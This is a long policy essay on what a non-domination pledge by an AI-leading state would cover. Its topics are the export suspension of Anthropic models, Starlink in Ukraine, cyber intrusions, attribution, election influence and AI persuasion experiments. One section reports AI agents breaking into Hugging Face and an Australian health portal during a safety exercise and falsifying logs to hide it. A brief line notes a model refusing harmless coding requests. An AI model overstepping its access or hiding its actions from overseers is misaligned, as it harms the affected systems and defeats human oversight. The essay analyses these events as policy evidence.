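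This explains the order itself well, but it fits less well with how the government lifted the controls. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while US allies had to wait a few more days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of US organisations at more than 100, including companies and federal agencies. The delay may have been caution, and it does not prove that anyone planned to cut Europe off. But it shows that the government chose who got access first, which it had not done when everyone lost access together.

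The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If the United States had given a non-domination pledge, the suspension would probably not have broken it on the coercion reading. The order was plainly the government's act, but nobody has shown that it demanded anything from another state or meant to take away another state's control of its affairs. Few users could have come to depend on a model released three days earlier. The complaint is much stronger on the capacity reading, because one government could withdraw the technology from the whole world within hours and no other government could stop it.

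### Starlink in Ukraine

A reported threat to Ukraine in February 2025 is closer to extortion, though it concerned satellite internet and not AI. Ukraine relied on Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and the United States wanted a deal on Ukraine's minerals. President Zelensky had turned down an American proposal. Citing three sources, Shalal and Roulette then reported for Reuters that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service, in *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. may cut Ukraine's access to Starlink over minerals deal*, one source said that Ukraine was told in a meeting with the US envoy Keith Kellogg that it faced "imminent shutoff" without a deal.

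Musk called the report "false" the next day but offered no evidence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. His denial is limited evidence against the report, because the accusation concerned what government negotiators had said, and he may not have known. Even if he had refused to cut the service, the negotiators could still have coerced Ukraine by bluffing.

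If the report was right, the other elements are fairly clear. Ukraine has the right to decide who may mine its minerals. It had built its wartime communications around Starlink and would normally have expected to keep the service, so losing it would have left Ukraine far below the predicted baseline. American officials could still have argued that they owed Ukraine no satellite service, which is the answer A gave about its sixth contract.

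It is uncertain what the negotiators said, and news outlets relayed the same Reuters report in different terms. Tyshchenko (2025), in *Elon Musk denies that Americans blackmailed Ukraine by cutting off Starlink*, wrote that negotiators were "considering" a cut-off, while Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* called it a threat. Considering a cut-off in private is not coercion, but mentioning one during a negotiation may well be, even if the speaker presents it as a friendly warning.

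### What outsiders can see

A state that wants to know whether A is keeping its promise can read A's published export rules and detect a complete cut-off. On 12 June, for example, the programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. According to the log in Willison (2026), the model answered at 6:57pm Pacific time, and the script got an error message at 6:59pm. Anyone with an account could have collected the same evidence.

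The terms on which A restores access are much harder to see. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. But when the government partly relaxed the controls a few days earlier, Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. Bove reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that they had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic has since published some commitments on security testing, including earlier access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards. If the two sides had also agreed on which foreign customers to serve first, outsiders would have had no obvious way to find out.

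Chip licences create the same problem for a buyer. B would know that its own application had failed, but not why its neighbour's had succeeded or what the neighbour had promised in return.

A supplier could also keep B connected but secretly give it worse service. The French AI and Digital Council claims that Fable 5 automatically throttled itself when users tried to train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Council gives no evidence, and limiting distillation could be a legitimate way to protect a product. Anthropic promises to tell users when it blocks a cybersecurity request and sends it to an older model. A supplier acting on a government's secret instructions would not give that notice.

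Willison's script could not have detected that, because a much weaker model can also say hello. B would have to send a fixed set of difficult questions every week and compare the scores. Even a clear fall in the scores would not show whether the supplier had become more cautious with all its customers or was punishing B. After the June dispute, for example, Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards, and the model began refusing more harmless requests during routine coding.

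## Cyber operations

Unlike a tariff threat or a licence condition, a cyber operation can work against B even if B neither trades with A nor uses its technology, because A's operators can break into networks that A had no part in building. They might do so to read B's diplomatic cables, copy a chemical formula for one of A's companies, keep a way into the control software of B's power grid, or switch the power off. All four begin with an unauthorised entry, so the entry alone does not show whether A has broken a pledge against coercion.

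| Operation | Breach on the coercion reading? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | A uses what it learned to blackmail B |
| Commercial theft | No, unless the pledge names it | A offers to stop if B changes a policy |
| Access placed in advance | Disputed | A lets B know about the access and attaches a demand |
| Disruption | Yes, if B loses control of a protected matter | The damage is trivial or unintended |

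### Espionage and theft

Governments routinely spy on each other and mostly tolerate it. If A reads B's cables, B's ministers can still vote as they like, so A has not coerced them. A pledge not to spy would also be hard to believe, since A would probably break it within days. Some states want stricter law. Costa Rica, for example, holds that cyber espionage may in some circumstances violate a state's sovereignty, but this is a different complaint from coercion.

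AI might make this tolerance of spying harder to defend. If A's models could read every message that B's trade ministry sent and estimate the worst terms it would accept, B would do badly in every negotiation with A, even though nobody had forced it to sign anything.

Commercial theft also leaves B's government free to make its own decisions. If a chemical company in B has its formula stolen, B loses some tax revenue. The harm could still be severe if A's companies used stolen designs to ruin B's only chipmaker, since B would then have to buy its chips from A. A pledge meant to cover this kind of harm would have to include it explicitly.

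### The understanding of September 2015

The United States and China agreed on such a clause during President Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

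The intent clause allowed ordinary spying. A Chinese agency could copy the plans of an American fighter jet for China's air force without breaking the promise, but it could not copy them to help a Chinese aircraft manufacturer win orders. An investigator who found the intruder on the American company's network would still not know whether the promise had been broken, because that depends on who received the plans and why.

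Xi described the promise more broadly than President Obama did. In the official White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi, through his interpreter, ruled out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning its purpose, while Obama included the words "for commercial advantage". A spoken summary is weak evidence that the two men understood the deal differently, but taken literally, Xi's version would have protected the fighter plans too.

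The narrow wording made agreement easier because each government promised to refrain from something it denied doing. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, and Xi said that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets. The wording also let Washington complain specifically about commercial theft without giving up its own espionage. But since neither government admitted to any past theft, neither could publicly close a programme.

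The promise was also limited to what governments did or knowingly supported. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked in return that each government take private hacking seriously when it learned of it.

Nobody had the job of deciding whether either side had kept its word. The two governments set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue, which would review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and he kept the option of sanctioning people and companies that stole trade secrets.

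Counting break-ins would not have shown whether the promise was kept. A fall could mean that the hackers had obeyed, become better at hiding, or moved to targets the promise did not cover. A rise could come entirely from military espionage, which the promise also did not cover.

A more recent accusation shows how much the intent clause allows. In Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, an unnamed cybersecurity expert alleges that a group operating from the United States has been stealing from Chinese semiconductor and AI companies since 2023. An anonymous claim in a state-run newspaper is weak evidence. Even if it is true, Washington could answer that it wanted to assess China's military technology and gave nothing to American companies.

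A mutual ban on stealing AI technology, modeled on the 2015 clause, would probably benefit the leader more than the states a non-domination pledge is meant to protect. Laggards have more reason to steal the technology than the leader does. The 2015 clause also did nothing to stop either government from hacking into the other's power stations.

### Disruption

Switching off a power station is the clearest way for a cyber operation to coerce a state, and several governments have published examples of what they would count as coercion. *Prohibition of intervention*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber-defence research centre in Estonia, quotes Canada's example of an attack on a major gas pipeline that compels a state to change its position in energy negotiations. Denmark mentions altering electronic ballots to affect the result of an election. Costa Rica mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's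 files until someone pays, when it interferes with the work of a state.

Governments disagree about what these examples have in common. According to CCDCOE, the Netherlands and Germany look for an attempt to change the victim's behaviour, as in the pipeline case. Australia and New Zealand ask whether the victim lost the ability to control or decide a protected matter. Denmark's definition belongs with the first group, but its example of secretly altered ballots fits the second better, because the attacker replaces the voters' decision and the state may never know.

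A pledge should state that taking away a state's control is enough to break it, so that it clearly covers causing a blackout without making a demand. With or without that statement, causing a nuisance for no particular purpose does not break the pledge.

*2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes three recent attacks that can be measured against this test. In one of them, in April 2025, hackers linked to Russia took control of a valve at a dam in western Norway and released water for several hours. Nobody was hurt, and the Norwegian government kept control of its policies. The attack was serious sabotage, but probably too small to count as coercion by itself.

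Just before Christmas 2025, a flood of malicious traffic made the French postal service's websites and online banking unreliable. The attack was close to the kind of nuisance that CCDCOE excludes, although it may have been more serious for people waiting for payments.

Later that month, attackers targeted many Polish energy sites at once, but Poland stopped them before they did much damage. If a Russian agency meant to take away Poland's control of its electricity supply, this is the strongest of the three cases, because whether an attack breaches the promise should not depend on how well the victim defends itself.

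None of the three attacks met the EU's definition of a "large-scale" incident, which requires an attack to overwhelm one member state or significantly affect at least two. Rottinger and colleagues argue that frequent smaller attacks can still add up to serious pressure. Judging each attack separately under a pledge would miss this cumulative effect, which is another reason to let a series of acts count as a composite breach.

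### Access that nobody has used

Intruders who could cause a blackout may wait for years without doing so. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI confirmed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt those organisations in a crisis or war.

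They inferred this purpose partly from the targets, which did not fit traditional espionage because some, such as water companies, hold few diplomatic secrets. *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp) contrasts the group with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which appears to collect intelligence. Both groups entered American telecoms companies, so the kind of target does not always reveal the purpose.

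The intrusions have continued. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on new research that traces a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon has entered hundreds of critical infrastructure networks.

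Suppose A has gained the same kind of access to B's grid. B does not know about it and has received no demand, so there is no extortion. B's engineers still run the grid, so B has not lost control of it. On the coercion reading, A has kept its promise, even though it could now do far more damage than the hackers did at the Norwegian dam. On the capacity reading, A broke its promise when it gained the access, because only A's own choice stops A from using it.

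B could call the access a failed or unfinished attempt to take control. A would answer that it was only preparing for a war it hoped to avoid, just as it aims missiles at B's airfields without firing them. The comparison is imperfect, because the missiles stay in A, while the access is inside a system that B's hospitals depend on, where it could cause a fault by accident. But A's answer is strong enough that B should not rely on the word "coercion" to cover the case.

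Unused access becomes coercive once the target knows of it and believes that the access depends on some policy. This may have happened at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. If they meant that the intrusions would continue until that support stopped, they were pressuring the United States to change its foreign policy. China would presumably reply that Taiwan is an internal affair and that the United States was the one intervening.

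It is unclear what the officials meant. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission. Because an admission is not a demand, even those who heard it could disagree about whether China was threatening them.

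Chinese officials had previously blamed the Volt Typhoon intrusions on criminals, and China still rejects similar charges. In a separate case in August 2026, US law enforcement seized internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reports that China warned the United States against "smearing" it. According to Global Times, a foreign ministry spokesman said the American statement lacked evidence.

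The spokesman also accused the NSA of placing the means to disrupt China's National Time Service Center, and said Washington had never responded. Each government therefore calls pre-positioned access dangerous when it accuses the other of having it. That gives them some common ground for a ban, but neither publicly admits to having any such access to remove.

A pledge could avoid disputes about purpose by listing systems, such as water, electricity and hospitals, that A must stay out of whatever its reason. A would lose little intelligence because these systems hold little of value to spies, which is why CISA found the choice of targets suspicious. A's military planners would lose more and would probably want an exception for power stations that supply B's bases.

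### Whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle

If placed access isn't coercion, B might still say it violates B's sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about whether violating sovereignty is a separate breach of international law.

One view is that sovereignty is itself a rule, so a state can break it by operating in another state's networks without permission, even if it coerces nobody. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed unanimously that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty. The other view is that sovereignty is only a principle from which states have derived specific rules, such as the ban on intervention, and that a state breaks the law only by breaking one of those rules.

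Some US government lawyers first proposed the second view, but the United States did not officially adopt it. The UK government did, stating in 2021 and again in 2022 that the general concept of sovereignty is not a sufficient or clear basis for any prohibition on cyber conduct beyond non-intervention, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*.

In 2023, every state that had commented except the UK treated sovereignty as a rule. More states keep publishing their views, including Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea in 2025, shortly before the last session of a UN working group on the subject (CADE, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*). *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) sorts such statements into three models, which treat sovereignty as an international authority, as only a principle,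 or as more than a principle.

The British view offers certainty, because a state knows it is safe as long as it does not coerce anyone. But it leaves a gap for operations that do serious harm without coercion. Lawyers who accept this view then have a reason to stretch the word "coercion" to cover those operations, which makes the test for intervention less certain.

Treating sovereignty as a rule does not settle B's case either. Norway, one of the states that does so, judges each operation by its nature, scale and consequences, according to CCDCOE. Access that has gone unused for three years has had hardly any consequences. But a rule against every unauthorised entry would forbid the espionage that nearly all states tolerate.

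The dispute matters for AI because training a model leaves valuable secrets on a few computers. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that states most need protection against other states' unauthorised access to their AI training systems. Existing law focuses on harmful effects or coercion, so it does not cover such access on its own. If A copied B's national language model without disrupting anything, B would find it hard to name the rule that A had broken, particularly if B had accepted the British view.

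A political pledge can forbid an act whether or not international law does, so A and B do not have to resolve any of this. They could write that A will not enter the systems B uses to train its models.

### How often victims name an attacker

B also has to find out who entered its systems. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project led by Heidelberg University. Its public *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

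EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* reports that someone eventually names a culprit for the vast majority of recorded incidents. It counts accusations by security companies, leaks by officials and claims of responsibility by hackers, not only formal accusations by governments. More than half of these attributions come within four months of the start of the incident, though some take 50 months or longer.

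In their study of attacks on EU members in 2025, Rottinger and colleagues describe most incidents as unattributed. Part of the difference may be that investigators had had little time before the data was collected in early February 2026. Ransomware gangs name themselves more often than other attackers because they want victims to pay, but public reports still linked only 23 of the 41 ransomware attacks to a particular group. Those reports mostly didn't name a country, and B would need to name a state.

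The time between an attack and its attribution has fallen since 2020. Bund and colleagues warn that this is partly because criminals and political hackers now advertise their attacks, sometimes exaggerating them. A state that wants to stay hidden can still avoid attribution for much longer. Russian military intelligence broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, and Estonia did not formally accuse it until September 2024. This was the first time Estonia had officially attributed a cyber operation to a foreign state. Bund and colleagues suggest that using a new procedure and combining the accusation with legal measures may have added to the delay.

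If B accused A, it would probably do so alone. EuRepoC recorded no joint attribution by several governments for any specific incident against an EU member in 2025, though it recorded five for targets elsewhere.

B might also have to rely on A's own experts. If the AI-leading state is the United States, the companies best able to detect its operations are American. Companies and officials in the United States attribute more cyber operations than those of any other country, and most attributions name actors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. This is partly because those actors carry out many attacks, but it may also be because so many of the investigators are American.

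Detection is also uneven across the four kinds of operation. According to SWP's *The Attribution Dividend*, governments and researchers have concentrated on attributing sabotage, which is the clearest breach. Placed access appears in the data only after someone discovers it, so no dataset can show how much remains hidden.

Identifying the group behind a cyberattack may still not show that a state was responsible. For years, many analysts believed that NoName057(16), which floods European websites with traffic, was a group of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025, the United States and its partners said that an organisation set up on the Kremlin's behalf had created the group and helped choose its targets, which, if true, would be strong evidence of state control.

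The same governments said that Z-Pentest, the group that opened the Norwegian dam, began when members of another group left because they were unhappy with how much money Russian military intelligence provided. This history shows a connection to the Russian state, but the members who left may also have stopped taking its orders.

### Intrusions by companies' AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported.

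On the facts made public so far, neither incident would break a pledge against coercion. Nobody has shown that a government ordered the intrusions or wanted anything from Australia. Even if the agent had been a human spy working for the United States, reading health records would have been espionage rather than coercion.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that AI incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks. A pledge would need to separate accidents from negligence within the first category. An intrusion is an accident if the company took reasonable care and its agents did something it could not have foreseen. It is negligence if the company knew, or should have known, that the agents could escape and ran the test anyway. It becomes state action if officials ordered or controlled it, or later adopted it, for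 example by keeping the stolen records for their own use.

The usual evidence of intent, such as falsified logs, is less useful when AI agents carry out an intrusion. When a human intruder falsifies logs, investigators reasonably infer that he knew he was doing wrong. The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs although no person is known to have told them to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. That aim explains their behaviour but is not evidence of what OpenAI intended, let alone the US government.

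Investigators would do better to look at what people did before and after the escape. They could ask what instructions the agents received, how the company had isolated them, and whether earlier tests had revealed the risk. A second escape is harder to excuse than the first, but although Australia's announcement came after the one about Hugging Face, that does not show which breach happened first or whether OpenAI already knew its agents could get out.

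A company's negligence would not normally make A a coercer, since A's government did not intend the harm. But if A knew that a company's agents kept entering B's hospitals and let the tests continue, B could fairly say that A had chosen to accept the damage. Many lawyers would call this a failure of due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. A pledge could count such a failure as a breach even without coercion.

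A might also stage an accident. Its intelligence service could ask a developer to test poorly isolated AI agents where they were likely to reach B's grid, then blame the software. It took years to connect NoName057(16) to the Kremlin, so B could not expect to expose such an arrangement quickly.

The parties could therefore agree on duties that apply whatever the cause. Once an AI agent from A entered B's systems, A would have to tell B, hand over the records, make the company delete anything it had copied, and stop similar tests until the fault was fixed. If A failed to do these things, it would break its promise, and B would not have to prove a motive. Paul Triolo makes a related suggestion for the US-China incident channel, where he thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger for notification.

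The deadline would need careful drafting, because the company may not know what its agents have done. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the deadline ran from the intrusion, A might miss it through no fault of its own, but starting it when the company found out would give the company a reason not to investigate.

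## Influence on public opinion and elections

A could change the result of B's election by hacking the computers that count the votes or by persuading people to vote differently. International law treats these two methods very differently, and a pledge that simply copied the legal test for coercion would not cover most foreign influence.

### Why persuasion is hard to call coercion

Persuasion doesn't fit coercion by extortion, because A demands nothing from B's government and threatens no harm. It also doesn't clearly fit coercion by loss of control, since B's voters still mark their own ballots. According to CCDCOE, states apply two main definitions of coercion to cyber operations, and neither covers mere persuasion or propaganda.

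Governments agree more readily about interference with the systems used to run elections. Those that have published their views all seem to accept that some cyber operations against elections are unlawful intervention, though they might not agree on which ones. Australia gives the example of a state that manipulates another state's electoral system to alter the result, in which case the target state has clearly lost control of its election.

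Some false messages have much the same effect as hacking. Suppose A texts voters in the opposition's strongholds that polling day has moved to Thursday. Those who believe it lose their votes, just as if A had deleted them. A false story that the opposition leader takes bribes is a harder case, because people who believe it can still vote for her, though A has misled them about the choice. Pettit's definition of interference includes deception, so it would cover this story. A lawyer could argue that the story is coercion, because a state governs itself through its voters, and whoever corrupts their information takes the decision away from the state. But voters also hear falsehoods from their own politicians, and few people would say that B loses control of its affairs each time.

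A severity test could limit the rule to campaigns that seriously disrupt B's political system. This test would be easier to apply to altered ballots, which investigators can count, than to a false story, because they can only estimate how many people would have voted differently without it. Funding rebels is a classic form of intervention, but it is unclear whether funding a political party or a newspaper also counts, or whether secrecy matters.

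### Where open persuasion might end

A pledge could specify which kinds of influence it forbids, and secret influence is an obvious one to start with. Helal distinguishes "white" psychological operations, in which a state speaks openly, from "black" ones, in which it hides or misstates its identity and spreads misinformation to interfere in another state's reserved domain. He considers only the black ones coercive. This distinction has some appeal because voters who know that A is speaking can discount what it says.

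But Helal's definition requires misinformation as well as disguise, so it would not clearly cover a state that steals a candidate's genuine emails and publishes them through an invented activist, much as Russian military intelligence did with Democratic Party emails in 2016. A rule against all secret influence would cover the leak, but it would also forbid a secret grant to a newspaper whose editor would go to prison if her government found out. And it would permit A to buy most of B's airtime for openly labelled broadcasts, leaving B's own parties with little chance to reply.

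A test based on falsehood would catch forged documents but miss stolen emails, since they are real. It would also allow the leading state to publish every true scandal about one party and none about its opponent. The test could also count an honest mistake as a breach, such as a broadcaster's wrong report of the number of deaths in a riot.

A limit on scale would restrain the broadcaster that bought up the airtime. But it would also rule out a popular foreign radio station that people choose to listen to, and it would allow a secret operation aimed at 5,000 voters in a marginal constituency.

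The parties could ban A from trying to influence B's public only during elections, when influence may matter most. But A could then spend the years between elections secretly turning B's public against an alliance. The ban would also stop A's embassy from correcting a false claim about A's army in the last week of a campaign.

Influence breaches the promise only if A's government directs it, but that direction alone does not make influence illegitimate, since the government directs its ambassador's speeches as well as its secret operations.

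A workable rule would probably combine some of these tests. A could promise not to hide its identity when it addresses B's public, and never to spread false information about how, when or where to vote. B would only have to prove that A had disguised the source of a political argument, not that the argument was false. A would have to give up secret support for B's dissidents, which some governments would refuse to do.

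### The Soviet pledge of 1933

The Soviet Union made the United States a much broader promise when the two countries established diplomatic relations on 16 November 1933. They did so through an exchange of letters, *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933). Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, began by promising to respect America's right to order its own life and not to interfere in its internal affairs.

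He also promised to restrain Soviet officials, and any organisation that his government controlled or funded, from acts "overt or covert" that might injure the tranquillity, prosperity, order or security of the United States. These acts included propaganda for changing its political or social order by force. The Soviet Union would not host groups that claimed to be the American government or prepared armed struggle against it. Finally, it would not permit any organisation on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order, even one that Moscow did not control.

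Roosevelt promised to do the same, but only within the limits of the US Constitution and laws.

By August 1934 the State Department had counted five breaches of the pledge, all involving the Communist International, or Comintern, a Moscow-based organisation of communist parties that worked for world revolution. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, a telegram to William Bullitt in Moscow, lists them. In December 1933, a month after the pledge, a Comintern meeting discussed the American Communist Party and adopted a programme that was binding on it. Another Moscow meeting heard a report on organising revolutionaries inside the American Federation of Labor. The department counted the attendance of American communists at each meeting as a separate breach. The fifth breach was a radio message urging the Daily Worker, the party's newspaper, to become a better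 "agitator and organizer".

The evidence was good because the organisations had published much of it themselves. But none of the five acts involved lying to American voters, and they would probably not have breached a rule against disguise and false voting information. Washington could object only because the pledge was so broad.

The Comintern was due to hold a full congress in the summer of 1935. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* reports that in early July the journalist Louis Fischer asked Bullitt whether the United States would protest if an American communist attacked it in a speech at the congress. Bullitt assumed that a Soviet agency had sent Fischer, who said he personally thought such a speech would break the Soviet pledge. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that it would be a violation for the congress to discuss the American party, adopt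 proposals for activity in the United States, or let American communists take part.

Litvinov treated the matter as a joke. When Bullitt raised the congress with him, Litvinov grinned and answered, "You know more about the Third International [the Comintern] than I do." He claimed that Stalin knew nothing about it either.

American communists spoke at the congress, which met from 25 July to 20 August. On 19 August Hull asked for the names of any Soviet officials who had attended or spoken, with a published source for each. Two days later Bullitt advised Roosevelt to handle the matter "from the domestic, not the foreign, political viewpoint". A government can therefore benefit at home from accusing another state of a breach, regardless of the effect abroad.

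On 25 August Bullitt delivered a formal protest to Nikolai Krestinski, the deputy foreign minister. Before reading it, Krestinski said that his government would reject it if it concerned the congress. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), an article in a German law journal that takes the protesters' side, reprints the main passages of the exchange. The United States relied chiefly on the promise not to permit subversive organisations and warned of "the most serious consequences" if the activity continued. Two days later the Soviet government answered that the American note contained no facts showing a breach. It added that it had never accepted any obligation concerning the Comintern, and that Washington knew this.

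Alexander Troyanovsky, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, meanwhile countered in a press statement that there was a campaign in the United States against the Soviet government. In the statement, which the State Department cabled to Moscow, he quoted the Bible on people who notice the mote in another's eye but not the beam in their own.

Hull replied through the press on 31 August, to avoid making the quarrel worse with another formal note. He argued that the pledge plainly covered the Comintern, because the Comintern was the world's leading communist organisation and was based in Moscow. He also argued that the Soviet government could not claim to be unable to stop the Comintern, because its power over people on its territory was absolute.

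Hull's reading of the text was better. Moscow's denial of responsibility for the Comintern answered a charge that it controlled or funded the organisation, but Moscow had also promised not to permit such organisations at all. Its factual objection was a little stronger. When Pravda published the congress's resolutions, Bullitt found no important reference to the United States in them, only a general programme for world revolution. Moscow could have argued that this programme was not aimed at the United States, though world revolution presumably included revolution there.

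Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan also protested, relying on their own agreements with Moscow. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in February 1936 that the Soviet government had denied responsibility for the Comintern and that Britain did not accept the denial (Hansard, 1936). The United States did not break off relations. It reduced its embassy staff in Moscow at about this time, but officials had planned the reduction beforehand, according to the contemporary newspaper report *Russian Reds*.

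### Whose speech a broad ban would restrict

Suppose A gave B the Soviet pledge today, word for word. B's exiled opposition runs a website from A's capital and calls for an end to one-party rule. B could say that the exiles aim to overthrow its political order and that A must therefore close them down. B could also complain if A's publicly funded broadcaster accurately reported that a bank in B was failing, since the report might injure B's prosperity.

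A ban this broad would help governments that censor foreign speech. They could invoke non-domination to silence critics abroad, and their own citizens would lose a source of news. The ban would also be unequal in practice, because a government that controls its press can order people to be quiet, while one with constitutional protection for speech often cannot. That would explain why Roosevelt qualified his promise. The Soviet Union could complain about American critics for years without being able to show that Washington had broken its word.

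This objection is strong against rules about what people may say, but weaker against a ban on disguised government speech. Exiles could still publish under their own names, and A's broadcaster could still report. A censoring government might still accuse every critic of secretly working for A, so B should have to show that A's government was involved.

Someone in B might answer that openness is not much protection if A's machines can argue better than any human.

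### Experiments on AI persuasion

The best recent evidence for that worry is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

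| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation each. Many returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

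AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

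A pledge that forbids only falsehood would be weak, because the leading state could use only true claims that favoured its side and probably lose little persuasive power.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the decision is small and immediate.

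Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A foreign campaign would probably have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them.

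### From experiments to state campaigns

These numbers do not measure what a real state campaign can do. The participants had volunteered for a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

The effect on public opinion would depend on how many voters the chatbots reached. If A's chatbots held such conversations with one in a hundred of B's voters and moved them by 12.9 points, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.13 points. If they reached half the voters, it would rise by more than six points. A rise in agreement would not translate directly into votes, since people can agree with a policy and still vote against the party that proposes it.

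Voters might also find the conversation less persuasive if it carried a label reading "paid for by a foreign government". Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but that label does not show who is behind the message.

According to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. These reports are evidence of the operators' methods, but not of how many people changed their minds. To measure that, researchers would need to compare people the campaign reached with similar people it did not, and covert operators have good reason to hide whom they reached. B might be able to prove that A ran a campaign but not that it changed any votes. This is another reason to count attempts as breaches and to consider their effect only when deciding how much A owes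 B in return.

### Assistants with no campaign behind them

Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. If companies from A, the AI-leading state, supply the chatbots that people use in B, A has a channel to an existing audience, which most covert campaigns lack.

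Suppose a teacher in B asks one of these assistants whether B should leave its alliance with A's rival, and the answer leans towards leaving. The teacher could not tell why from the answer alone. The company may have trained the model mostly on writing from A, where that view is common, or adopted a policy on controversial subjects without thinking about B. It may also be trying to please A's government, or officials may have ordered it to change the model's answers.

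Only the order would clearly make the answer A's act. Without one, no government has disguised its voice, and there may be no false statement or election involved. The influence could still be larger than that of any secret campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. On the capacity reading, B has a complaint as soon as it depends on assistants whose political answers it cannot check or replace, but on the coercion reading it probably has none.

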